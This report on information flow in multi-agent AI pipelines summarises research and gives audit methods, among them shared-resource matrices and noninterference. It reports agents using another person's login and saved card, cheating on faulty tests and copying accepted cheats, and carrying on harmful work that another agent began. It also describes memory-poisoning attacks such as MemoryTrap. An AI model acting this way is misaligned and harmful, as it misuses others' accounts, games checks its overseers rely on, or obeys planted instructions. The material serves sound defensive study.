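The agents rarely used these logins. In the tests with ordinary search results, DeepSeek Flash acted in another user's account in 0 to 3 of 60 runs, depending on how the entries were worded. The researchers therefore treat exposure, use and harm as separate events:

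chance of harm = chance of exposure × chance of use once exposed × chance of a change once used

An auditor who counts only exposures assumes that agents use everything they see, which would have greatly overstated the risk here.

The results changed when the researchers replaced the user's login with someone else's and presented it as part of the user's records. Each of the seven models then used the wrong login in 28 to 33 of 35 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 31 runs and changed the other person's account in 15 of them. Since every run was exposed, the formula gives 1 × 31/35 × 15/31, or a 43% chance of harm. In one run with DeepSeek Flash, the agent bought the earbuds the user had asked for with another person's saved card and passed every check for the task.

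A foreign entry is most dangerous when it supplies information the agent lacks. In the Tampere study, agent 1 already had its answer and ignored the 77 it found, while agents 0 and 2 needed a number they didn't have and used the one in the store. Similarly, when So and colleagues put the user's own login next to the other person's, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 almost stopped using the other person's. If the Payer opens its memory only when an account number is missing, it does so when it is most likely to accept whatever it finds.

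In 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether each entry named its owner, misuse occurred in 92 runs without the names and in 1 run with them. Much of the misuse returned when the researchers wrote the wrong owner's name. The name therefore has to come from a reliable record of whom the agent was serving, rather than from the agent's guess.

Labels may work less well for preferences. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) labelled each stored preference with its user and told agents that the current user's preferences took priority. Agents still sometimes applied another person's preferences, such as one for business-class flights. They may treat another person's taste in flights as a useful suggestion, even though they can recognise that a password belongs to someone else.

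### Poisoned memory

Memory poisoning means deliberately planting an entry that will influence an agent later. In the main tests of *MemoryDojo*, researchers from Microsoft and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute added one malicious text to the result of a tool call in the first task. The agent then did ordinary tasks, each in a new context, so the text could affect them only through memory. The researchers' example is an email that falsely claims the user wants all outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. The agent might leak only one invoice without memory, but it could leak every later one if it stores the claim.

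They compared five memory systems in 93 series of related tasks, using the model GPT-5.6-Luna:

| Memory system | What it keeps | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks that followed it | Runs with at least one later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% | 46% |
| Graphiti | A graph of facts and relationships | 98% | 33% | 8% | 25% |
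| Letta | Several levels of memory | 99% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original episodes | 98% | 86% | 20% | 39% |

The columns largely follow the text from when it is written to memory to when it affects an agent. Graphiti stored the text almost every time, but its searches return facts about relationships, and these often omitted the malicious part. An auditor who inspected only the store would therefore have overestimated how much of the malicious text later agents read. Mem0 stored less of the text, probably because it extracts facts instead of saving everything. In four of the systems, agents followed the text in about a quarter of the tasks where they retrieved it.

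These results came from text that the researchers had not adapted to the memory system. They then used another model to improve the text over several rounds, giving it a description of the system and feedback from trial runs. The share of runs with a later effect rose to between 30% for Graphiti and 71% for A-MEM. The attack was weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks covered several subjects. Under those conditions, agents followed the text in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. A test that starts with an empty memory may therefore overstate the effect in a system that has been running for months.

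Deleting the original entry may not be enough, because if an agent follows a planted instruction, the record of that task also goes into memory. In A-MEM, about 40% of the retrievals that contained the original, unadapted text included a copy from such a record, with or without the first entry.

The delay also makes poisoning harder to detect. In the Homeland Security News Wire article *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories*, a security researcher describes 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. In some, the planted text changed the agent's behaviour gradually or had no effect until a particular request arrived. Tests that examined one step at a time could miss these attacks until late in the interaction. If the invoice company tested the Payer only on the day the Reader saved a fraudster's note, it might find nothing wrong.

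#### MemoryTrap and the authority of stored notes

An entry's effect also depends on where the software puts it in the context. Claude Code keeps notes about a user's preferences and projects in files on the user's computer. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions. Cisco's researchers found that the model treated the notes as rules from the user.

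Software that came with an untrusted project could change these files once the user agreed to install it. The change reached the notes for all the user's projects, so it affected later, unrelated sessions. In a demonstration, the altered agent recommended an unsafe way to store a secret key and gave no warning. Cisco's researchers call the method MemoryTrap. OWASP, a software security organisation, includes memory poisoning in its list of the main risks for agents, and its *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* connects MemoryTrap with that entry.

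Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user's account on the computer, including programs that run under it, and that users are responsible for checking the software they install. This is a reasonable limit on what a coding tool can guarantee, since a malicious program with the user's rights can do a lot of damage without touching the agent's memory. But the memory allowed a single installation to keep influencing unrelated projects, through files a user might never think to check.

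#### A warning about another agent's notes

Software can also warn the reading agent that an entry may be unreliable. In *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, Argha reports a test at Arcade.dev in which the server put a notice before stored text, saying that another agent had written it and it might be out of date. This reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%, which the Agentic AI Foundation called a large improvement but a terrible security boundary. Argha acknowledges that some kinds of attack remain unsolved. The result is hard to compare with others because Argha's summary of the talk omits the models' names, the number of trials and a definition of the contamination.

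The experiments with logins suggest that the benefit of a warning depends heavily on the model. When So and colleagues added the owner's name at the end of each entry and a caution that earlier sessions had sometimes served other users, DeepSeek Flash's misuse fell from 31 of 35 runs to 1. For gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, it fell only from 30 to 23. If the invoice company relied on such a warning, it would have to retest it whenever it changed the Payer's model.

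## How leaks, errors and bad habits spread along the extra paths

A note in a shared store can spread beyond the first agent that reads it. That agent can repeat it in a message, save it somewhere else or start working the way it describes, and other agents can then pick it up. The damage from one extra path therefore depends on how many agents can be reached through it and how readily they pass things on.

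### Leaks that the final answer hides

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents tell each other more than a task requires. The 1,000 tasks, such as scheduling a patient's next appointment, came from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical task included 29 private fields, and experts had judged only three of them necessary. Five models did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. A run counted as a leak if an unnecessary private field appeared in the final answer, in a message between the agents or in their shared memory.

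| Where private data leaked | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% of runs | 27.2% of runs |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Checking only the final answers would have made two agents look safer than one. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the agents leaked something along the way but not in the final answer. That figure is a share of all two-agent runs, including those without a leak, although El Yagoubi and colleagues call it the share of violations that an audit of final answers misses. Since 68.9% of the runs leaked, such an audit would have missed about 60% of the runs with leaks (41.7 ÷ 68.9).

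Attacks made little difference to how often agents leaked in messages, which happened in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks. In a smaller set of tests without attacks, the rate was only 28% to 35%. The researchers attribute the gap between the two sets of tests to attacks, but their own figure of 69.3% without an attack contradicts this.

Their definition of a leak is strict, as they acknowledge. It applies even when a coordinator sends an unneeded diagnosis to a worker in the same hospital and no outsider learns anything. But the result shows how much unneeded information agents pass along with the work, and anyone with undeclared access to the messages or memory receives it too. In a smaller sample, agents also sent unneeded private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model, and some tools store what they receive.

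Every run with a leak in memory also had one in a message or the final answer, so counting memory did not increase the number of runs with a leak. This is unsurprising with two agents, because the worker and the coordinator were already exchanging messages. In the invoice company, by contrast, the Payer can read things in the memory store that were not in any message sent to it.

About 82% of the leaks were paraphrases, such as a statement that a balance exceeds $50,000 in place of the exact figure. An auditor who searched the invoice folder for exact values would miss these paraphrases. Filtering the final answer doesn't reduce leaks inside the system. In one set of tests, a filter cut leaks in the answer from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%.

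### More agents, more recipients

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* takes up the question of what happens when a system grows. Its researchers ran 485 of the *AgentLeak* tasks in six arrangements of two to ten agents, mostly with LangGraph and the model Qwen3-32B. The share of tasks with a leak anywhere hardly changed, staying between 60.6% and 62.8%. But larger arrangements contained agents that had no right to the data, and the data often reached them:

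| Arrangement, without an attacker | Tasks in which private data reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 0% (there are no added agents) |
| Coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four, seven or ten agents that can all message each other | 44.1% to 45.6% |
| Seven agents in a hierarchy | 49.9% |

The last figure rose only to 52.2% with the strongest attacker. Going from four connected agents to ten made almost no difference, so an auditor can't estimate the risk by counting agents.

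The choice of model mattered more. In the larger arrangements, the rates were 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash and 57% to 66% with GPT-5-mini. Gemini's average was low, but its rate varied widely by kind of data. In the hierarchy, its agents rarely passed on account numbers or salaries, but they passed on internal notes in 36.4% of cases.

Agents revealed a value in 25.9% of exchanges where another agent asked them to confirm it, compared with at most 2.7% of any other kind of exchange. A Checker that asks the Reader to confirm a supplier's details, in order to verify them, could therefore cause a leak.

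The researchers also looked for cases in which one agent could infer a private value from hints, or two agents could infer it by combining what they had seen. They found no confirmed case among about 179,000. In these tasks, private data spread because agents repeated it, which is easier to trace than inference.

### When distance stops protecting

A long pipeline gives some protection because each agent may leave something out. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with one agent that held private data and another that tried to obtain it by asking helpful-sounding questions. The other agents cooperated on the task. In each of up to ten rounds, every agent received its neighbours' latest replies and wrote a new one. The tests covered different network shapes, four to six agents and four models.

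One of their networks was a chain of four agents, like the invoice pipeline, although its links ran in both directions. The table shows how much of the private data the attacker obtained when the other agent was at the end of the chain. The last column gives the average for a network in which all four agents were neighbours:

| Model | One step away | Two steps | Three steps | All four connected |
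|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 10.6% | 4.8% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.4% | 12.8% | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 5.3% |

The Reader and the Payer are three steps apart in the drawing, but only one step apart if they share a folder. In the table, Llama's rate is 4.8% at three steps and about 30% at one. This increase is probably near the upper end of what a shared folder could cause, because agents in the experiment received their neighbours' replies automatically, while the Payer may never open the folder. For the two GPT models, the differences are small compared with the variation between repeated tests.

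Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds, and later rounds added little. If the company emptied its folder only at the end of each run, it might be too late to prevent most leaks. Dates and places leaked most often, while social security and card numbers almost never did.

Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical networks with few shortcuts. In their experiment, however, information could move only along the links they had set up. Their advice works in a real system only if the effective graph is as sparse as the intended one.

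*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* has the best evidence that a shared store can remove the protection that distance between agents gives. The paper tested the seven-agent hierarchy in both AutoGen, where agents pass messages, and LangGraph, where they share a state. In AutoGen, private data reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs when at least one such agent was a direct neighbour, but in only 2.8% when all of them were further away. In LangGraph, the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%.

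This is probably because each AutoGen agent along the way has to repeat the value in its own message, and often doesn't. LangGraph's state keeps the value available to later agents even if nobody repeats it. The frameworks also differ in scheduling and other ways, so the shared state may not explain the whole gap. But the invoice folder would keep information available in much the same way.

Private values often arrived with errors. In a separate comparison of eight frameworks, the researchers checked items such as account numbers, names and phone numbers against the originals. Agents reproduced 87% of them correctly in AutoGen but only 26% in LangGraph. If the Payer used a miscopied account number, it might pay a stranger instead of the supplier or the fraudster.

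None of these studies measured paths that nobody had declared or thought to record. Liu and colleagues covered only the links in their networks, and *AgentLeak* covered mainly the messages and memory of two agents. The October study recorded seven channels, including tools, memory and logs, but explicitly excluded all others. A request hidden in the name of a folder in a package cache, as happened at OpenAI, would not have appeared in any of the results. A real system with the same diagram could therefore leak to more agents than these studies found, and their results can't be used to estimate how many more.

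### Cheating learned from a shared record

Agents can also pick up each other's habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It was told not to tailor its code to the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

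Every agent worked in its own copy of the problem, but agents in teams could also open a shared file of teammates' earlier submissions. The software labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" otherwise. In the first team experiment, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents ran on GPT-5.6-luna, the model Vaid used most. With GPT-4.1, a single accepted cheat in the file raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

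Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. When a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the rate fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. One explanation is that even a rejected cheat showed agents a method that could pass the test, while every honest solution they tried had failed.

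Agents also cheated without seeing an example. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when one sentence told them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. An ordinary instruction about how the system handles results can therefore lead to the first cheat, which can then spread to other agents through a shared record.

#### Networks, new tasks and warnings

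Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without any labels. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. Some of the growth may have had another cause. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail the test led 14% of agents to cheat.

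The habit did not last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. It lasted longer within a single conversation, where 70% of agents cheated on their next problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on very little of the habit. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat in long-term shared memory would have a lasting effect.

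An honest agent could slow the spread by warning the others in time. A warning in the team's chat cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the cheat had no label. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. In a related experiment, a note that an honest agent left in the shared file instead of the chat had almost no effect.

The model mattered here too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. The tasks were also unusual in that honest agents couldn't succeed, so agents doing ordinary business work may copy each other less.

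Still, the invoice company could create similar conditions. Suppose it runs several Matchers that save their finished work in a shared folder. One Matcher can't find the order for an invoice, so it uses an old order for the same amount, and the Checker approves the match. The other Matchers may now read an example, marked "approved", of how to get a difficult invoice through. The company's rule still holds, because no text has gone from the Reader to the Payer without passing through the Checker, but the Checker's approval is now less reliable.

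Vaid's experiment openly gave its agents a record for sharing work. An undeclared store might have a weaker effect if agents rarely opened it, although the Tampere agents read each other's entries without being told that the store was shared.

### Taking over unsafe work

An agent may also inherit a task halfway through, as the Payer does on the company's retry route. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, researchers at Tencent tested what happens when the earlier work is unsafe. They used 20 simulated tasks in areas such as refunds, medical email and software releases. Each model received every task in three forms: a legitimate assignment, an openly harmful request, and harmful work that another agent had begun, with an instruction to continue. They counted a run as harmful only if the new agent itself carried out the prohibited action.

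| Model | Legitimate task | Openly harmful request | Unsafe work to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Three of the models were much more likely to do harm when continuing another agent's work than when asked directly for the same thing. Qwen already did harm so often when asked directly that its rate could not rise much. Its difference of five percentage points comes from only three tasks, one of which showed the opposite effect.

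A test with legitimate tasks would have made all four models look fairly safe. But each percentage is based on 20 runs, and even a model that does no harm in 20 runs could do harm up to about 14% of the time. The inherited work was also artificial, so agents might respond differently to what they find in a real shared folder.

### When one case becomes many

The Tencent researchers use a model from epidemiology to explain how a rare failure could affect many agents. In its simplest form, it is:

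R0 = d × q

R0 is the average number of other agents to which one agent spreads an unsafe behaviour. Here, d is the number of agents it reaches while its unsafe state lasts, and q is the chance that each of them adopts the behaviour. The unsafe state ends when the agent corrects itself or someone stops or resets it. An agent that reaches two others an hour for three hours has a d of 6.

Suppose the invoice company runs dozens of Matchers, and one starts using old orders for difficult invoices. At first, each Matcher shows its notes only to the Matcher that takes over its queue, so d = 1. If q = 0.3, R0 = 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. The company then introduces a shared store, and six other Matchers read the notes before anyone corrects the first. Now d = 6 and R0 = 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, although no Matcher has become easier to influence.

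With R0 = 0.3, the problem soon dies out. The first Matcher affects an average of 0.3 others, those affect 0.09 more, and so on, for an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 1.4 affected Matchers, including the first. With R0 = 1.8, the average number of newly affected Matchers is 1.8 at the first step, then 3.2, 5.8 and 10.5. The chance that the first Matcher affects at least one other rises from 30% to 1 − 0.7⁶ = 88%.

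An R0 above 1 makes a large outbreak possible but not certain. In this example, there is a 12% chance that none of the six adopts the habit. The company could also bring R0 back below 1 without closing the store. Correcting the first Matcher in half the time would reduce d to 3 and R0 to 0.9.

The formula leaves out how often an agent starts misbehaving by itself, which affects how soon a first case appears. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong independently, the chance of at least one case in 10,000 decisions is 63%. Making first cases rarer would delay an outbreak but wouldn't stop one from growing once it began.

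#### What the model assumes

This version of the model treats all agents as alike, each contact as independent and the supply of unaffected agents as unlimited. It also treats q as constant, whereas in Vaid's experiments a single label changed how many agents copied a cheat. d counts only agents that receive the material, so a store that six agents can read doesn't make d equal to 6 if only two ever open it.

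For agents of different kinds, the researchers use a matrix that lists how many agents of each kind one affected agent of a given kind will affect. R0 is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, roughly the factor by which cases multiply at each step in the long run. In the invoice pipeline as drawn, R0 is 0 for any q, because every chain of influence ends at the Payer after at most three steps. If a folder lets each of the four agents reach the other three, influence can return to agents it has already passed through, and R0 becomes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 when q = 0.3.

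At that value, the model predicts an average total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 affected agents, but the system has only four. The model is therefore more useful for showing which changes make spread easier than for predicting the size of an outbreak in a small pipeline.

The Tencent researchers tested separately whether supposedly isolated runs could exchange data and whether an agent would continue unsafe work it was given. They did not observe a full cascade, in which agents find a path, adopt unsafe behaviour and pass it on through several further agents, and they did not measure d or R0 in a working system. They warn against using the 40% to 95% results as q, because those results cover only prohibited actions that agents carried out, while q also includes harmful steps that agents only propose. The test also didn't measure whether an affected agent would influence the next one. In Vaid's networks,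 cheating grew over several rounds, which is closer to a full cascade, but it spread along links that the experiment had provided.

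## Auditing the design: listing resources and computing who can reach whom

A leak or a bad habit can spread among agents only through the connections between them. An auditor can find these connections in the configuration and code by listing everything the agents share, marking who can change each item and who can observe it, and searching the resulting graph for routes around the Checker.

Kemmerer developed the method in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), long before language models, to find covert channels in secure computer systems. It works from a plain-English description, a formal specification or program code, so an auditor can start with whatever exists. Kemmerer advised repeating it on the code, because descriptions leave things out. In the paper's example, the English description of a small file system omitted an item that the formal specification included. Kemmerer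 also warned that finished code can add channels when something runs out of space.

### Listing what agents can touch

Suppose the invoice company cleans up its pipeline after its year of changes. It gives the four agents separate accounts again, switches off the memory feature and the cache, and removes the retry route. It then restricts each remaining shared resource to the agents that need it, and asks an auditor whether its rule now holds.

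The auditor needs the agents' tool code and account permissions, the orchestrator's settings, and the deployment files, which list the folders, databases and network addresses that each agent's container can use. An engineer who worked on the early operating system Multics gives a useful rule of thumb on the history site Multicians: any dynamically shared resource is a channel. If one program gets a different result because of what another program did, information has passed between them.

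Each resource may need several entries. Kemmerer listed attributes instead of whole resources, because one program may be able to see only whether a file is locked while another sees only its size. For agents, the list might look like this:

| Resource | Attributes to list separately |
|---|---|
| Folders and package stores | File and folder names, contents, sizes, times of last change |
| Databases and memory stores | Keys, values, the order of search results |
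| Credentials | The secret itself, and everything it gives access to |
| Caches | Stored results, and whether a result is already there |
| Queues | Contents, order, length |
| Quotas | The amount left |
| Logs | Entries, and which agents can read them |
| Settings | Prompts, tool descriptions, routes between agents |

Listing folder names separately may seem fussy, but OpenAI's agents left each other notes in exactly that place.

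An agent's credentials can let it do more than its list of tools suggests. An agent with only fixed tools can do only what their code does. But if one tool runs commands, the auditor should assume that the agent can do anything its account permits and use any other credential it can read.

Settings are easy to forget because invoices don't pass through them. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a framework for working out who can trigger a high-risk action, notes that workflow diagrams omit powers to change the workflow itself. An agent that can edit the orchestrator's routes could remove the Checker from the pipeline without passing any text to the Payer.

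### Filling in the matrix

Kemmerer's matrix has a row for each attribute and a column for each operation, such as reading or locking a file. An R ("reference") means the operation reveals something about the attribute, and an M ("modify") means the operation can change it. A supplier lookup, for example, gets both letters in the daily quota's row because it uses up part of the quota and fails when none is left.

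For a pipeline, the auditor first fills in a column for each tool and then merges the columns of all the tools that an agent can call. Starting with tools makes it easier to notice a lookup that also saves something. The invoice company's matrix might come out like this:

| Attribute | Reader | Matcher | Checker | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the intake folder | M | R | | |
| Match notes | | M | | R |
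| Verdict in the approval record | | | M | R |
| Supplier lookups left today | R, M | R, M | R, M | |
| Run log | M | M | M | M |

The Payer reads the match notes because they contain the payment reference. A row matters only if one agent has an M and a different agent has an R. The log's row therefore doesn't matter now, but it would if the company added an agent that reads logs to diagnose failures.

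Kemmerer then examined each remaining R and reached one of four conclusions: a legal channel already connects the two programs, the channel reveals nothing useful, the sender and receiver are the same, or a potential covert channel exists. Kemmerer was looking for ways around the access rules, so he could set aside any case where one program had permission to write an object and another had permission to read it. In the invoice company, those cases are the main problem, because the permissions may allow far more than the drawing shows. An auditor of agents therefore has to compare each one with the arrows in the drawing and count it as legal only if it matches them.

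Timing channels are harder to find this way. Kemmerer gave separate conditions for them, including access to a clock and a way for one program to slow another down, but *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of University of Texas course slides, describes the matrix as a method for storage channels only. The invoice company can reasonably start with storage channels, since sending a fraudster's account number through delays is impractical.

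### From the matrix to a graph

To turn the matrix into a graph, the auditor draws an edge from each agent with an M in a row to every other agent with an R in that row. If w agents can write an item, r can read it and b can do both, the number of edges is:

edges = w × r − b

When all n agents can read and write the item, this becomes n(n − 1). Four agents give the 12 edges of the company's original folder, and twenty give 380, compared with 19 arrows in a drawn pipeline. If only three of the twenty can write and all of them can read, the number of edges falls to 3 × 20 − 3 = 57.

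*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a pipeline with four roles (Supervisor, Researcher, Validator and Executor) that run in a fixed order and communicate through one shared state object. If every role can read and write the whole object, each can reach the other three, so the design has 12 directed edges but only three handoffs.

The invoice company's matrix is sparser. The intake folder gives an edge from Reader to Matcher, the notes give one from Matcher to Payer, and the approval record gives one from Checker to Payer. The quota connects the Reader, Matcher and Checker in both directions, which adds six edges. After adding the three message arrows and removing duplicates, the auditor has eight of the twelve possible edges.

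In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) builds a similar graph for all of a company's agents. Two agents share an edge only if one can write something the other can read, or if they can communicate directly. Parisel counts direct communication in both directions, because an agent that delegates a task also reads the reply. If the Payer sent confirmations to the Checker, the invoice company's graph would have a ninth edge.

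Parisel also omits edges whose importance falls below a threshold the company sets. In the paper's worked example, this removes one of the five places where one agent can read what another writes. Someone searching for a bypass should keep every edge, since a path may depend on one that looks unimportant by itself. A threshold may still help a large company decide what to review first.

#### Why a list of reachable pairs is not enough

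The transitive closure of a graph contains every pair of agents where one can reach the other in one or more steps. To compute it, the auditor starts from each agent and follows edges until there are no new agents to reach. The result is an upper limit on what can spread, because it assumes an agent might pass on anything it has read.

The drawing's closure has six pairs, because the Reader can reach three agents, the Matcher two and the Checker one. The effective graph's closure has nine, because the Reader, Matcher and Checker can each reach all the others. The three new pairs run backwards, from the Matcher to the Reader and from the Checker to both, and exist only because of the quota. The pair the company cares about, Reader to Payer, is in both closures, since the Reader is supposed to reach the Payer through the Checker. Someone comparing the two closures would therefore notice a harmless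 quota and miss any route around the Checker.

*ResidualAuth* (2026) proves a general form of this problem for graphs of delegated permissions. Many graphs can have the same closure and still differ in what remains connected after someone removes a link. A four-agent pipeline has three possible forward shortcuts: Reader to Checker, Matcher to Payer, and Reader to Payer. Adding any combination of them leaves the closure unchanged, so 2³ = 8 different graphs share it, and six of those have a route around the Checker.

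### Deleting the Checker

A better test is to delete the Checker and all its edges, then see whether the Reader can still reach the Payer. If it can, at least one path bypasses the Checker.

In the invoice company, the search starts at the Reader and gets to the Matcher through the intake folder. From the Matcher, it gets to the Payer through the match notes. The bypass is:

Reader → intake folder → Matcher → match notes → Payer

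A fraudster's request could take the same route. The Reader saves the invoice, the Matcher copies "supplier has new bank details" into its notes, and the Payer finds that claim next to the payment reference.

A reviewer who checked the agents two at a time would have missed this, because the Reader and the Payer share no resource. Each permission also looks reasonable, because the Matcher needs the intake folder to do its job and the Payer needs the payment reference.

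Kemmerer's own closure method finds such paths inside the matrix. In one of the paper's examples, a login operation reads the password file and updates a list of active users. Any operation that reads this list gets an indirect R for the password file, because the list may reveal something about the file. In the same way, the Payer gets an indirect R for the intake folder, where the Reader already has an M. The auditor should compute the closure with the Checker's column removed, because otherwise the legitimate route will produce the same indirect R.

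The auditor should delete the agent but keep the resources it uses. If the Reader could also write to the approval record, the graph would still need the edge from the Reader to the Payer through that record. If another agent could log in with the Checker's account, that agent's column would still need to include the account's permissions.

It also helps to run the test twice, once with every edge and once with only the edges that carry text. The invoice company fails both. If its only bypass were a lookup quota shared by the Reader and the Payer, it would fail the first test and pass the second, because the Reader could make the Payer's lookups fail but couldn't send it an instruction.

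Reachability is a limited measure of harm. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* points out that an ordinary graph can't represent an action that needs two approvals at once, or any three out of five. If the bank also required a member of staff to confirm each payment, a path from Reader to Payer would show that text could reach Payer, but not that a payment could go through. A diagram can also understate the risk if it shows two approval steps as independent when the same administrator can change both.

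### Time order and runs that never overlap

A path works only if events happen in the right order, which is the last of Kemmerer's conditions for a storage channel. For the bypass through the notes, the order is:

Reader writes → Matcher reads → Matcher writes → Payer reads

The company's normal sequence fits this. But suppose the Matcher adds comments about suppliers to the notes only at the end of the day, after the Payer has finished. If the company deletes the notes overnight, the Payer never sees the comments. If it keeps them, the Payer reads them the next morning, and text from one of Monday's invoices can affect Tuesday's payments, even though the two runs never overlap.

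To represent this, the auditor can draw each agent once per run, with edges through lasting stores from earlier runs to later ones. The number of connections grows quickly. With one lasting store that the Reader can write to and the Payer can read, 30 daily runs contain 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 pairs in which an earlier Reader can reach a later Payer. The drawing should also include agents from other systems that use the store, such as the procurement team's.

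An auditor rarely has to draw all this. The graph without times contains every edge, so it covers all the runs. It may also contain paths that information could never follow, which the auditor can remove using time order. Removing them is safe only if software enforces the order and reliably empties the store. A retry or an orchestrator that chooses the next agent itself can change the order, and a run that crashes may leave its notes behind.

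### The drawing as a formal rule

So far, the company's rule has been a sentence about what may reach the Payer. A formal version makes it possible to say exactly what a system has to do to satisfy it. Let u ⇝ v mean that agent u may influence agent v directly. The drawing then permits:

Reader ⇝ Matcher, Matcher ⇝ Checker, Checker ⇝ Payer

Each agent may also influence itself, and the drawing permits nothing else.

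In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced a definition of security called noninterference. One party does not interfere with another if nothing it does can change what the other later observes. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, expresses this as a comparison. Take any sequence of actions α and any agent v. Let purge(α, v) be the same sequence without the actions of agents that may not influence v directly. The system is secure if, for every α and v:

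what v observes after α = what v observes after purge(α, v)

Unlike a list of resources, the definition also covers channels that nobody has thought of, because it doesn't mention folders, caches or permissions.

This definition is too strict for a pipeline. For the Payer, the purge removes everything the Reader and the Matcher did, since neither may influence the Payer directly. The Checker then has no invoice to approve, so the Payer observes no approval. In the full sequence the Payer does observe one, so the definition rejects a pipeline that works exactly as drawn. Adding Reader ⇝ Payer and Matcher ⇝ Payer would fix that, but it would also permit the direct contact the company wants to prevent.

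#### Influence through an intermediary

Rushby's version, which builds on work by Haigh and Young, permits influence that goes through the right intermediaries. It is called intransitive because Reader ⇝ Matcher and Matcher ⇝ Checker don't together imply Reader ⇝ Checker. The purge now works backwards through the sequence:

1. Start with a set that contains only v.
2. Take the last action that remains to be considered. If the agent that did it may directly influence any agent in the set, keep the action and add that agent to the set. Otherwise, delete the action.
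3. Repeat until no actions are left to consider.

Rushby calls the result ipurge(α, v), and the system is secure if v observes the same thing after α as after ipurge(α, v).

For example, suppose four actions take place before the Payer looks up what to pay:

| Step | Action | Original purge | Intransitive purge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reader sends the fields of invoice 4471 | Removed | Kept |
| 2 | Matcher finds the order | Removed | Kept |
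| 3 | Checker approves the payment | Kept | Kept |
| 4 | Reader saves a remark about new bank details | Removed | Removed |

The set starts with only the Payer. The Reader may not influence the Payer directly, so we remove step 4. The Checker may influence the Payer, so step 3 stays and the Checker joins the set. Step 2 stays because the Matcher may influence the Checker, and step 1 stays because the Reader may influence the Matcher. The Payer can therefore use the result of the first three steps, but it must observe the same thing whether or not step 4 happened. If the Payer sees the remark in a shared folder, the system breaks the rule.

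#### Connecting the rule to the matrix

Nobody can test every possible sequence of actions, but Rushby proved a theorem that makes this unnecessary. A system satisfies the intransitive rule if, whenever one agent can change an item and another can observe it, the rule permits the first agent to influence the second directly. This condition holds when every edge in the matrix matches a permitted arrow.

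The theorem also justifies deleting the Checker when a company accepts some extra edges, such as those from the quota. If the auditor treats every edge in the effective graph as permitted, the theorem guarantees that influence follows only those edges. So if every route from the Reader to the Payer goes through the Checker, the Reader can affect the Payer only if the Checker acts in between. This argument is useful because Rushby reports a subtle flaw in an older method, which removed the intended channels and then proved that the remaining parts were isolated.

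The theorem assumes that an agent's outputs and the changes it makes depend only on what it can observe, and that it changes only what the matrix permits. The list of resources therefore has to be complete, and software has to enforce the permissions. In Google's ADK, the ban on transfers between sibling agents existed only in the prompt, so software did not enforce it.

Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied both the matrix and a version of noninterference to the design of a real system, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target, and compared the two methods' strengths and weaknesses.

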